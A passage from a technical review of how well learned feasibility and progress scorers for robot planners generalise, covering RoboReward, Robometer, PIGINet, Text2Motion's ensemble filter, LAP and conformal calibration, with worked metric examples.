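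Running times also vary between papers. SayCanPay took one and a half times as long as LLM-Planner in the WorMI paper, about three times as long in the TMoW paper, and slightly less time in the MuSix paper. Different hardware alone wouldn't change which method is faster, so the programs or settings must differ. The reported intervals cover only repeated runs of one implementation, so they leave out variation between implementations, which is probably larger.

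The success rates also measure whole systems. The closest thing to a control without scorers is the language model alone, which the WorMI and TMoW papers tested. In VirtualHome, SayCanPay beat it by 59 and 53 points on familiar cases, and by 38 and 42 points on new tasks and scenes. Correct feasibility information and a learned value model together therefore still helped on unfamiliar cases, though less than on familiar ones. How much of that benefit came from the value model is unknown. Ruling out impossible actions can by itself help a weak proposer a great deal, as it did for Flan-T5 on familiar episodes in the original VirtualHome tests. A run with the simulator's feasibility information and no value model would show how much the value model adds, and whether it adds anything on new tasks.

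## What tests of the scoring model alone show

Researchers can measure a scorer's accuracy by comparing its predictions with known answers, but they can't infer it from the planner's success rate. Several groups have made this comparison for scorers other than SayCanPay's.

Most of those scorers are vision-language models, which take in images or video together with text. They use a recording of a robot to estimate how much of a task it has completed. A planning scorer has to predict the outcome of a step that nobody has taken yet. A model can be good at perceiving outcomes but poor at predicting them, or the reverse. For example, it might detect in a recording that a drawer stayed closed but fail to predict that the drawer would jam.

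### Accuracy, precision, recall and order

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. It can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a feasibility model judges 1,000 candidate steps, of which the agent could carry out 100. A model that rejects every step is 90% accurate but useless. Another model accepts 120 steps, 80 of them correctly, which makes it 94% accurate. Its precision, the share of accepted steps that are feasible, is only 67%, so a third of the steps it accepts would fail if the planner tried them. Its recall, the share of feasible steps it accepts, is 80%, so the planner loses a fifth of the feasible steps to the veto. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, which is high only if both are high.

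Models that estimate progress need a different measure, value-order correlation, which compares a model's estimates for the frames of a successful recording with the order of those frames. It is 1 if the estimates rise steadily, near 0 if they have no relation to time, and −1 if they fall steadily. Some papers correlate the estimates themselves and others only their ranks, so figures from different papers aren't strictly comparable.

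Value-order correlation is the rank correlation between a model's progress estimates and time, so a model that correctly lowers its estimate when the robot drops something gets a lower score. If true progress over five frames is 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, perfect estimates have a correlation of 0.9. A model that counted frames, regardless of what the robot did, would have a correlation of 1.

Kendall's tau measures whether a model ranks successful attempts at a task above partial successes and failures, which is closer to what a planner needs. It is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.64 means the model orders 82% of pairs correctly.

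### A feasibility predictor on new objects

*Sequence-Based Plan Feasibility Prediction for Efficient Task and Motion Planning* (Yang, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIGINet and reported an early direct test of it. Like SayCanPay's scorer, PIGINet judges plans before the robot moves. The robot rearranges food in simulated kitchens. A symbolic planner writes many lists of actions, such as opening a fridge door and picking up a tomato, that could achieve the goal. A motion planner then looks for collision-free movements that carry out a list. This may take 30 to 60 seconds per list, and many lists fail because a door blocks the arm or a pot has no room left. PIGINet estimates each list's chance of success before the motion planner runs. The planner discards lists that score below 0.5 and tries the rest in order of score.

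PIGINet is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its inputs are the plan's list of actions, the goal, the facts of the starting situation (including object positions and door angles), and pictures of each object from up to six simulated cameras. CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, converts the pictures and words into numbers. PIGINet evaluates the whole plan at once, so it can account for how later actions constrain earlier ones. For example, the number of doors to open depends on what has to go inside.

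The training labels came from real planning attempts. For each problem, Yang and colleagues generated up to 100 lists and tried them until one worked. The list that worked became a positive example and the failed ones became negatives, so PIGINet learned from a kind of failure that SayCanPay's training data lack. But Yang and colleagues also labelled lists that involved handling irrelevant objects as negative, whether or not the robot could have carried them out. This mixes usefulness into the feasibility score, much as SayCanPay's contrastive loss does.

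Yang and colleagues picked three food models and three fridge models. For each one, they removed every problem whose goal mentioned it, trained on the rest, and compared accuracy on seen and held-out objects. The two accuracies were about equal each time, though the paper shows them only in a plot. In a further test, the scoring model was trained on food, and the robot then had to move staplers between fridges. The planner saved about as much time as it did with food.

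The paper credits CLIP's pretraining and the data augmentation, which randomly cropped, blurred and recoloured the training pictures and so made the model less sensitive to colour and texture. This is plausible, but no version was trained without CLIP or without augmentation. The task may also have been easy, because whether a plan works depends largely on door angles and free space, which don't change when a stapler replaces a tomato of similar size.

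The test also leaves out most of the changes that caused trouble for SayCanPay. PIGINet was trained separately on each family of problems, and the held-out objects appeared in the same family, with the same actions and similar goals and plan lengths. Only one food or fridge model was new at a time. A held-out fridge may have appeared in training as the place the robot took the food from, since only problems with that fridge in the goal were removed. The result is good evidence that a feasibility model can handle a new object, but little evidence that it can handle longer plans or new goals.

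PIGINet's mistakes also do less harm than SayCanPay's. If PIGINet overrates an infeasible list, the motion planner rejects it and tries the next one. On test problems, the planner usually tried only one to four infeasible lists out of 50 or 100 before finding a solution. SayCanPay's planner has no such check, so an overrated step goes into the plan.

### Uneven errors across robots and scenes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on recordings of real robots. Its benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. Each model sees the instruction and the video and gives a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The paper reports mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one.

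Lee and colleagues' own model, RoboReward 8B, which they trained from the general model Qwen3-VL 8B, had the lowest error at 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69 and GPT-5 at 0.81. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.91. Newer models have since overtaken several of these, so the ranking is dated, and the variation within each model's results is more informative. The table shows results for seven of the 23 video sources.

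| Source and type of task | RoboReward training examples | RoboReward 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD, pick and place | 2,384 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| KAIST, pushing and turning objects | 406 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.49 |
| LSMO, reaching past an obstacle | 97 | 0.49 | 1.42 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Berkeley RPT, picking and stacking | 1,069 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
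| RT-1, moving kitchen objects | 3,988 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Austin VIOLA, laying a table, making coffee | 167 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| UTokyo, unfolding a towel with two arms | 161 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 1.79 |

RoboReward's training data included every source in the benchmark but none of its instructions, so the model was tested on new tasks with familiar robots. Its error still ranged from 0.10 to 1.39 across sources. Sparse data may partly explain the two worst results, which came from sources with fewer than 170 training examples each. But the amount of data can't explain all the variation, because the error was lower for LSMO (0.49, with 97 examples) than for RT-1 (0.83, with 3,988). All four models had difficulty with the towel videos.

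Training on robot data reduced Qwen3-VL's error for 19 of the 23 sources, but raised it from 0.70 to 1.20 for Austin VIOLA. The benchmark has only 60 examples from that source, but the pattern resembles SayCanPay's results in blocks in bowls, where specialised training worsened performance on inputs that a general model already handled well. Someone with a robot like the one in Austin could not foresee this problem from RoboReward 8B's excellent average.

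### Manufactured failures and real ones

Most of the videos available to Lee and colleagues show successes, so the team made failures from them by either changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. Real failures came from RoboArena, a collection of trials on a single type of robot.

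Trained on all these examples, the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward had an error of 0.85. The error rose to 1.08 without the shortened videos and to 1.45 without either kind of manufactured failure. In the last case, every training video from outside RoboArena had the top score of 5, so the model could do well in training by giving a 5 to any video of a robot like the ones in those videos. This is a likely reason for its poor results.

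This experiment partly measures how well the training matched the test, since the benchmark's failures for those robots come from the same two procedures as the training examples. The manufactured examples made no useful difference on RoboArena's real failures, where the error was 0.81 with them and 0.80 without. GPT-5 mini also helped plan and check the manufactured examples, which may have favoured it in the ranking, although people verified every example in the test.

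Some of the individual mistakes are large. In one recording, a robot missed the handle of a drawer, which stayed closed, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked the model what the video showed, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It had apparently described what usually happens next instead of what happened in the video. In another recording, the robot did open the drawer, and the model gave it a 2. In a third, a toy monkey was still in the air above a towel, and the model gave full marks for placing it on the towel.

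Errors like these matter when a robot learns from the scores. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to move the monkey onto the towel, and tested it in 20 trials. Success rose from 5% to 75% when a person supplied the rewards, to 50% with RoboReward 8B, and to 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

### Rising progress and real success

Progress labels for a successful recording can rise from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, but a failed attempt has no such obvious labels. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, therefore also trained their model on comparisons. Given two recordings and an instruction, Robometer learns to choose the recording that carries out the instruction better. The pair may be a success and a failure at the same task, recordings of two different tasks, or a success and a copy with part of it reversed, so that the robot appears to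 undo its work.

Robometer is based on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and was trained on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. Liang and colleagues tested it on new recordings from familiar sources and, separately, on several hundred recordings made at three universities in scenes absent from training. Three of the six bodies in this second set, which include human hands, were also absent from training.

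| Model | Value-order correlation, familiar | Value-order correlation, unfamiliar | Kendall's tau, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted with shuffled frames | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ReWiND, a smaller network trained on Robometer's data | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

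All five have a higher value-order correlation on the unfamiliar recordings. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to have helped, so those recordings were probably easier by this measure. Comparing the two columns therefore can't show how much accuracy the models lose on new scenes. Kendall's tau would be more informative, but Liang and colleagues calculated it only for the unfamiliar set because all the failures in the familiar set come from simulation.

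Another of their experiments gives a better idea of the loss. They tested Robometer on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, before and after training on it. Tau rose from 0.44 to 0.80, which means the model went from ordering about 72% of pairs correctly to about 90%. Both tests used the same collection, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gain. This suggests that even a million varied recordings don't make up for a lack of data from the specific case.

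The value of comparisons and real failures shows up clearly when the team removes them. These results are for the unfamiliar recordings:

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Average gap between success and failure scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

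Value-order correlation barely changes, while tau doubles. The first model's estimates rise smoothly over a successful video, but it scores a success only 0.08 higher than a failure on a scale from 0 to 1. High value-order correlation is therefore poor evidence that a scoring model can tell good attempts from bad ones.

Robometer's accuracy also depends on the task. On 100 recordings of seven tasks in new scenes, its F1 score for detecting failures averaged 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B. Robometer scored 0.94 for moving a banana and 0.58 for folding a towel.

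### Which training objective transferred best

Robometer did better than RoboReward even with the same training data, but the two models still differ in design. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) varied only the training objective. For each objective, they trained SigLIP2, a model that matches images with text, on the same 132 expert recordings from Meta-World, a simulator of robot-arm tasks. They held out three tasks for testing: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

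Pair accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to whichever of two moments had the higher true reward. It was measured on 10,000 pairs per held-out task, drawn from random and imperfect attempts, and guessing would be right half the time. Value-order correlation was measured on 50 expert recordings per task. The table averages pair accuracy over all three tasks and gives value-order correlation with the three camera views combined.

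| Objective | Pairs in the right order | Button | Drawer | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 without training | 47% | −0.56 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| Triplet | 69% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| R3M | 66% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| TCN with text | 66% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| VIP with text | 58% | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.31 |
| VIP with text and images | 56% | 0.57 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| LIV | 52% | 0.43 | 0.80 | −0.01 |

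The triplet objective transferred best on average, and it is also the simplest. It requires a later frame of a recording to match the instruction better than an earlier frame does, by a fixed margin:

loss = max(0, match of earlier frame − match of later frame + margin)

The triplet objective's lead over R3M and TCN is small, and the test had only three new tasks. TCN with text has the loss closest to that of SayCanPay's feasibility model, because both take negatives from the same recording and from a different one. It did nearly as well as the triplet objective, so this type of contrast doesn't in itself prevent transfer to new tasks.

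No objective produced useful progress estimates for opening a door. Roy and colleagues see a need for methods better suited to tasks with several stages, but most of the objectives did well on opening a drawer, which also requires the arm to reach the handle and then pull. On the door, the triplet model still ordered about 65% of pairs correctly, although its estimates hardly rose during an expert's attempt. A scorer can thus do better than chance on random moments and still give no useful guidance towards the goal.

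### Precision and recall on LIBERO

LIBERO is a simulator of household tasks for a robot arm, with separate suites for new objects, new goals, new arrangements and long tasks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, collected about 10,000 recordings for each of the four suites and compared two models' outputs with the known outcomes. The models were Robometer and Qwen3-VL, the latter used without training on LIBERO for this purpose.

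| Suite | Qwen3-VL: precision | Qwen3-VL: recall | Qwen3-VL: F1 | Robometer: precision | Robometer: recall | Robometer: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 90.6% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Goal | 61.1% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 8.9% | 13.4% |

Qwen3-VL and Robometer both judged attempts in the Object suite very well. In the Goal suite, Qwen3-VL missed three quarters of the successes and Robometer missed more than nine in ten. Nearly three quarters of the attempts that Robometer labelled successful had failed. Qwen3-VL also did well on the arrangement and long-task suites, where Robometer did worse.

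Robometer's training data included recordings from all four suites, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain its collapse. The test recordings may have differed from the training recordings in some other way, such as how the robot failed. The threshold for accepting an attempt may also have been too high for the Goal suite. A lower threshold would raise recall, but the low precision suggests that the scores themselves were poor. A scorer can therefore fail on a task that counts as familiar, and this failure might not show up in a test that compares only seen with unseen tasks.

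### Mistakes from which the robot recovers

Most tests of progress estimates use recordings of attempts that either go smoothly or end in failure. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) released ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping the object, and then recovers. Annotators marked the frames in which each mistake occurs.

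Value-order correlation penalises a correct drop in estimated progress, so the team compared the estimates with a target that falls during a mistake and rises again afterwards. By convention, the size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts and how fast progress was rising before it, not on how much work the robot has to redo.

The REMORA model keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If two levels look likely, it chooses the one closer to its previous estimate. The comparison model, SARM, is an earlier progress estimator that the team trained on the same targets.

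| Task | Test recordings (with mistakes) | REMORA: average error | SARM: average error | REMORA: rank correlation | SARM: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 196 (1) | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | 120 (25) | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

REMORA's error was three times as large on the bottles as on the parcels. Mistakes were far more common on the bottles, but the tasks also differ in other ways. SARM put the frames of the bottle task in slightly better order than REMORA did. Replacing REMORA's way of choosing among likely levels with the median of the predicted levels raised its error on the bottles from 0.033 to 0.060, a change larger than its lead over SARM, and slightly lowered its error on the parcels.

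These small errors were measured under the most favourable conditions, because training and testing used the same two tasks and the same robot. Every recording also ends in success, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognise a failed attempt.

### From judging videos to scoring the next step

A model that judges videos can score an untried step if a second model generates a video of what the step would do. Wang, Yu and colleagues used this method to train a robot's control model. A world model generated a video of the outcome of the robot's intended movements, Qwen3-VL judged whether the task had succeeded, and the control model learned from those judgements.

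In their tests on the Object suite, Qwen3-VL judged real recordings almost perfectly. But when the world model had not been trained on the suite's objects, its videos were poor, and training the robot raised its success rate only from 46.4% to 47.2%. After the team trained the world model on 500 recordings from the suite, the same judge helped raise success to 79.8%. The weak point had been the prediction of the outcome. A planning scorer has to make that prediction itself, so high accuracy on finished videos does not guarantee good scores for future steps.

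The tendency to give failed attempts high scores does carry over, because it comes from training on too few failures. SayCanPay's training contains none. A planner makes the problem worse by choosing the candidate with the highest score. Robometer's results with progress labels alone raise a particular concern about value models, since SayCanPay's value targets also follow an expert's progress, apart from the easy negatives from other plans. A value model could match these targets well and still fail to distinguish a useful next step from a wasteful one.

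The closest parallel to SayCanPay's scorers is a small classifier that Wang, Yu and colleagues trained on ten expert demonstrations per suite. Its positive examples were the ends of those demonstrations, and its negatives were earlier moments and moments from other tasks. When they trained the robot with this classifier as the judge and a world model that had never seen the suites, the robot's average success fell from 43.4% to 31.7%. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, it rose to 49.4%. The classifier had far less data than SayCanPay's scorers and had to judge generated videos that looked unlike its training data, so the size of the drop may not carry over to them. But the result shows that a scorer trained on a few successes can lower a robot's success even when its negatives are built much like SayCanPay's.

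The unevenness across robots and scenes probably carries over too, since a planning scorer also learns from a limited set of environments. Visual errors, such as mistaking a closed drawer for an open one, matter for planners that use a camera but not for SayCanPay's own scorers, which take text as input. The good results on new scenes may not carry over, because Robometer and Qwen3-VL have had far more training than a BERT model trained on a few hundred plans, and their input shows how the attempt ended.

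A planner relies on the scorer to rank the right next step above the other candidates in the same situation. Banerjee's ScienceWorld test of a feasibility model measures this, but none of these video tests does.

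## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and rejecting the score

A scorer that errs on unfamiliar inputs would do less harm if the planner could tell when to ignore it. Several systems try to make this possible by adding a check on each score, whereas TMoW adjusts the model during the task. When a score fails the check, the planner can discard the step, ask a person, or call a larger model.

### How Text2Motion estimates feasibility

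Lin and colleagues' Text2Motion plans for a robot arm with four skills: picking, placing, pulling with a hook and pushing with a hook. Each skill has a policy that chooses the details of the movement, such as where to grip, and a dynamics model that predicts where the objects will end up. Each skill also has a Q-function that estimates its chance of success, as in SayCan.

These Q-functions learned from much better data than SayCanPay's scorers did. The team simulated a million attempts per skill, including failures, and used 800,000 of them for training. Precision and recall were above 95% for every skill.

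To judge a sequence, the planner evaluates the first skill in the current state, predicts the state that would follow, evaluates the second skill there, and so on:

p(sequence succeeds) ≈ Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)

where each s is a state, each a is the details of a movement, and H is the number of skills. This part of the system comes from Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues (2022), in *STAP*, who explain why the Q-values should be multiplied and not added. Ten skills with Q-values of 0.9 have the same sum as nine with 1 and one with 0. The first plan has a 35% chance of success, while the second is certain to fail.

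The planner also searches for the movement details that maximise the product, because an early choice can limit a later one. For example, the robot may need the hook to pull a distant block closer. Gripping the hook near the wrong end works for lifting it but leaves too little length to reach the block.

The language model first generates five complete plans. The planner keeps those whose predicted outcome meets the goal and selects the one most likely to succeed. If none qualifies, the language model proposes five next skills. The planner adds the skill with the highest product of language-model score and Q-value, and the language model generates complete plans again from that point.

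### Rejecting a skill when the ensemble disagrees

The language model may propose a skill that makes no sense in the current state, such as placing a dish that the robot isn't holding, and the Q-function may overestimate the skill's value.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, Lin and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight Q-functions for each skill. The eight should agree on familiar inputs, because the same data constrain them all, but they may extrapolate differently on unfamiliar ones. The planner rejects a skill if the variance of its eight Q-values reaches a threshold.

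Lin and colleagues describe in an appendix how they set the thresholds. For each skill, a program generated 100,000 invalid combinations of state and action, such as picking up the table. The team didn't need to simulate these, since their reward is known to be 0, and the whole process took less than an hour on one processor. The variances on these inputs were about ten times as large as those on the training data, and the team set the thresholds between the two, at 0.10 for picking and pulling, 0.12 for placing and 0.06 for pushing. They don't report rates of missed detections or false alarms.

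These thresholds tolerate a good deal of disagreement. The following cases are invented, and assume that the Q-values lie between 0 and 1:

| Eight Q-values for a pick | Average | Variance | Result at a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | accepted |
| four at 1.0, four at 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.09 | accepted |
| seven at 1.0, one at 0 | 0.88 | 0.11 | rejected |
| four at 1.0, four at 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | rejected |

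The filter can remove many moderately overrated skills, but not the most overrated ones. Numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), so if the eight Q-values for a pick average more than about 0.89, their variance can't reach 0.10. The corresponding averages are about 0.86 for placing and 0.94 for pushing.

The calibration also covers only actions that are invalid in any scene, such as picking up the table, which a program can list in advance. A threshold that separates these actions from the training data may not detect an object with a new shape or a crowded shelf. Such cases are harder to list, and the correct score for them is not always 0.

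### Why 82% against 13% does not measure the filter

Lin and colleagues compared Text2Motion with earlier language-based planners on six tabletop tasks, such as moving three boxes onto a rack, with ten random arrangements of each. Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of the trials and the earlier planners in 13%. These were versions of SayCan and of Inner Monologue, a similar system that also gives the language model feedback on the task's progress.

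Every planner in the comparison used the filter, along with the same skills and Q-functions, so the gap doesn't measure the filter's effect. The main difference is that Text2Motion plans over the whole sequence, while the other two choose one skill at a time by its value in the current state. On the first two tasks, the step-by-step planners completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but succeeded in at most 20% of the trials. This is what one would expect if their early choices often blocked later steps.

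The ensemble filter's contribution to the 82% is unknown, because neither of the paper's two ablations (tests that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its effect) examined the filter. One replaced the rule for ending a plan, and the other counted how often each planning mode contributed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes the Text2Motion study as a chapter but adds no test without the filter. Repeating the 60 trials without it would be a simple way to measure its contribution.

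### A planner with and without a filter

The thesis does contain such a comparison, taken from the STAP study, for a different filter. Agia and colleagues used SCOD, which estimates the uncertainty of a single trained Q-function from its training data. A symbolic planner, not a language model, supplied the skill sequences.

In one problem, the robot had to fetch a block that might be out of reach, and all the inputs were of a familiar kind. The planner succeeded 97% of the time without the filter and slightly less often with it. In the other problem, the robot had to put a fixed number of objects on a rack and could choose which ones. Some objects were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot's base, which were positions absent from the skills' training. The planner with the filter did much better on this problem than the planners without it, though the study shows these results only in a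 plot.

This is the most direct evidence that detecting unfamiliar inputs helps a planner. However, the conditions were favourable because the robot could always choose an upright block instead of the tipped-over one. The filter would not have helped by rejecting the tipped-over block if the task had required that block.

The two filters also behave differently when every candidate is unfamiliar. Text2Motion compares each candidate's variance with a fixed threshold, so it can reject them all. The planner that used SCOD dropped a set number of the most uncertain plans, so some always remained, however unreliable their scores.

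Agia describes a third option, which subtracts a penalty instead of rejecting anything:

adjusted score = Q-value − α × uncertainty

Suppose an unfamiliar step has an average Q-value of 0.88 and a variance of 0.11, and a familiar step has an average of 0.70 and a variance of 0. The unfamiliar step scores 0.77 and ranks first when α is 1, but scores 0.55 and ranks second when α is 3. If there is no familiar step, the planner can still take the unfamiliar one. Agia writes that experiments have validated versions of this kind, but gives no figures for them.

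### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

An ensemble measures how much its members disagree, and they can agree even when they are all wrong. The eight members in Text2Motion have the same design and learned from the same data, so they may make the same mistakes.

Research on offline reinforcement learning suggests that this is common. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attempt to make ensemble members differ by training each on a separate part of the data. The members still differed very little, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were too low.

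*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) identifies one cause. Suppose that the members agree on a familiar action a, and consider an action a distance k away in direction w. For a small step, member i estimates roughly

Qᵢ(a + kw) ≈ Qᵢ(a) + k × (slope of Qᵢ in direction w)

If the Q-functions in an ensemble have the same slope with respect to the action, they still agree at an action outside the data, even if they all overestimate its value. One method needed as many as 500 Q-functions to learn stably on a simulated hopping robot. A proposed remedy is to train the Q-functions to have different slopes, so that they disagree sooner as the action moves away from the data.

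A planner makes this problem worse by searching for high Q-values. In each of ten rounds, Text2Motion samples 10,000 possible trajectories and moves its search towards the ten best. The filter checks the variance only afterwards. The search can therefore lead to movements that all eight members overrate.

*Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that ensemble disagreement is a valid measure of uncertainty if the training data cover every direction in the model's feature space. When the recorded data don't cover every direction, training can add randomly generated unfamiliar actions with deliberately lowered targets. Text2Motion also generated unfamiliar actions, but used them only to set the thresholds. The team could also have trained on them, since their reward is known to be 0.

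An ensemble would probably work less well for a scorer like SayCanPay's than it does in Text2Motion. Its members would all start from the same BERT model and train on the same few hundred plans, so they would learn the same errors from the expert's habits, such as a fixed order of blocks, and the variance between their scores would stay small. The contrastive loss also leaves the scale of the scores undetermined, so two members could rank the candidates identically and still give different raw scores. Each member's scores would therefore need rescaling to add up to 1 across the candidates before the variance is computed. These are inferences from the training method, since Hazra and colleagues didn't use an ensemble.

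### Asking a person

A robot that is unsure can also ask for help. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) combines a feasibility score with the language model's confidence to decide when to ask. The system is also known as LBAP.

In LAP, the language model writes several possible next actions, labels them A, B, C and so on, and answers a multiple-choice question about which one to take. The probability of each letter serves as the model's confidence in that action. LAP multiplies each probability by the action's feasibility score and keeps every action whose product is above a threshold. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

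LAP's feasibility scores need no training on data from the robot. The simplest is 1 if every object in the action is on the list of objects in the scene, and 0 if not. This rules out "pick up the coffee cup" when the user mentions a cup that isn't there. Another score is the probability that the language model answers "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe. It can rule out putting a metal bowl in the microwave, which the first score allows if both objects are in the scene.

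Mullen and Manocha compared LAP with KnowNo, a 2023 system that uses only the language model's confidence. In a real kitchen setting, at a 70% success rate, LAP asked for help in 42% of cases and KnowNo in 63%, so LAP asked a third less often. In a simulated task with blocks and bowls, at a 60% success rate, LAP asked for help in 8.9% of cases and KnowNo in 30.1%. Both systems used GPT-4, which is now dated, but the comparison holds the model fixed.

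The team tried thresholds from nearly 0 to 0.7, plotted success against requests for help, and compared the two curves at 70% success, which the robot had not been given as a target in advance. The result shows that the combined score separates good actions from bad ones better than confidence alone, but not that anyone could have picked the right threshold beforehand. The systems also received a correct list of the objects in the scene. In 20 further trials, a vision-language model supplied the list instead, and in four of them it listed objects that were not there.

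The same study includes a small test of how training affects generalisation. The team fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on simulated instructions but withheld some kinds of ambiguity, such as particular vague words for an object or a place. Fine-tuning raised requests for help by 14% on average, largely because the model did worse on the withheld kinds. Fine-tuning only the step that chooses among the options lowered requests by less than 5% on average, but again the robot asked more often when the ambiguity was new. This error was a safe one, because the robot asked more questions instead of acting wrongly.

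A person's patience limits how often a robot can ask for help. The kitchen tasks mostly involve picking up and moving one object. If a robot had an independent 42% chance of needing to ask at each step of a ten-step plan, it would complete fewer than 1 in 200 plans without asking.

### What a calibration guarantee assumes

KnowNo sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses solved examples to guarantee how often the right action will be among the options. Suppose there are 99 calibration tasks with known answers, and the goal is to include the right action 90% of the time. The method records the model's confidence in the right action for each task, sorts the 99 values, and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold for keeping an action. If a new task comes from the same source, the model's confidence in the right action is equally likely to fall at any of the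 100 places in the order. It has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, so the options include the right action 90% of the time.

The argument assumes nothing about the language model, so it holds even if the model is badly overconfident. But it does assume that the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kitchen breaks that assumption. If confidence in the right action falls below the threshold in 30% of the new tasks, the options include that action only 70% of the time, and nothing in the calculation reveals the change. A wrong action may even be the only option left, in which case the robot takes it without asking.

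Multiplying in a trained feasibility score adds another way for the guarantee to fail. The threshold then applies to the product, so a colour that is new to the scorer can break the guarantee even if the language model is as reliable as before. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines a smaller change, in which the model and tasks stay the same and only the settings for running the model differ between calibration and use. With matching settings, eight small models reached an average coverage of 90.2% against a target of 90%, but that validity did not carry over to different settings.

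Coverage can hold even when the guarantee no longer applies. *CoFineLLM* (2025) calibrated a robot planner for 95% coverage, and coverage stayed at that target on 80 missions with new objects. However, these missions belonged to the same four categories as the earlier ones, and 80 are too few to reliably detect a true coverage a few points lower. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into logical formulas for a robot, still did reasonably well without its guarantee on 20 scenarios from a different source.

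Robust versions of the method extend the guarantee to every source of tasks within a stated distance of the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) combines this with a generative model that produces synthetic data for the changed environment, and reports reliable coverage in seen and unseen simulated settings. The designer has to describe in advance what might change and by how much. Allowing for more change also leaves more options above the threshold, which leads to more questions.

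### Calling a larger model

A larger model can replace the person. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (Siva, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) introduces A4D, which uses a small trained model for most judgements and calls a vision-language model when the small model is uncertain.

A4D judges whether an object in a picture has a property such as "movable" or "graspable". This is narrower than the feasibility of a step, because a cart is movable in general even if a locked door stands in the way. The system builds on CLIP, which turns pictures and words into points in the same space. For each property, A4D draws a line from the point for the opposite term to the point for the property itself, and finds where the picture falls along it:

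position = (picture − opposite) · (property − opposite) / |property − opposite|²

A position of 0 matches the opposite of the property and a position of 1 matches the property, so any position above 0.5 counts as a yes. Siva and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on labelled pictures to sharpen this distinction, then used a separate set of labelled pictures to convert positions into probabilities. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, A4D treats any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain.

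The table gives the share of correct judgements, in per cent, without any calls to the larger model:

| Test | A4D | CLIP without fine-tuning | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar property, familiar kind of object | 94.2 | 48.1 | 78.9 |
| Familiar property, new kind of object | 86.3 | 59.4 | 79.4 |
| New property, familiar kind of object | 60.8 | 30.8 | 85.4 |
| New property, new kind of object | 60.5 | 40.0 | 82.5 |

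The small model beats GPT-5.4 on the properties it was trained on, even for new kinds of object, but falls more than 20 points behind it on new properties. How an input differs from the training data matters more here than how much it differs.

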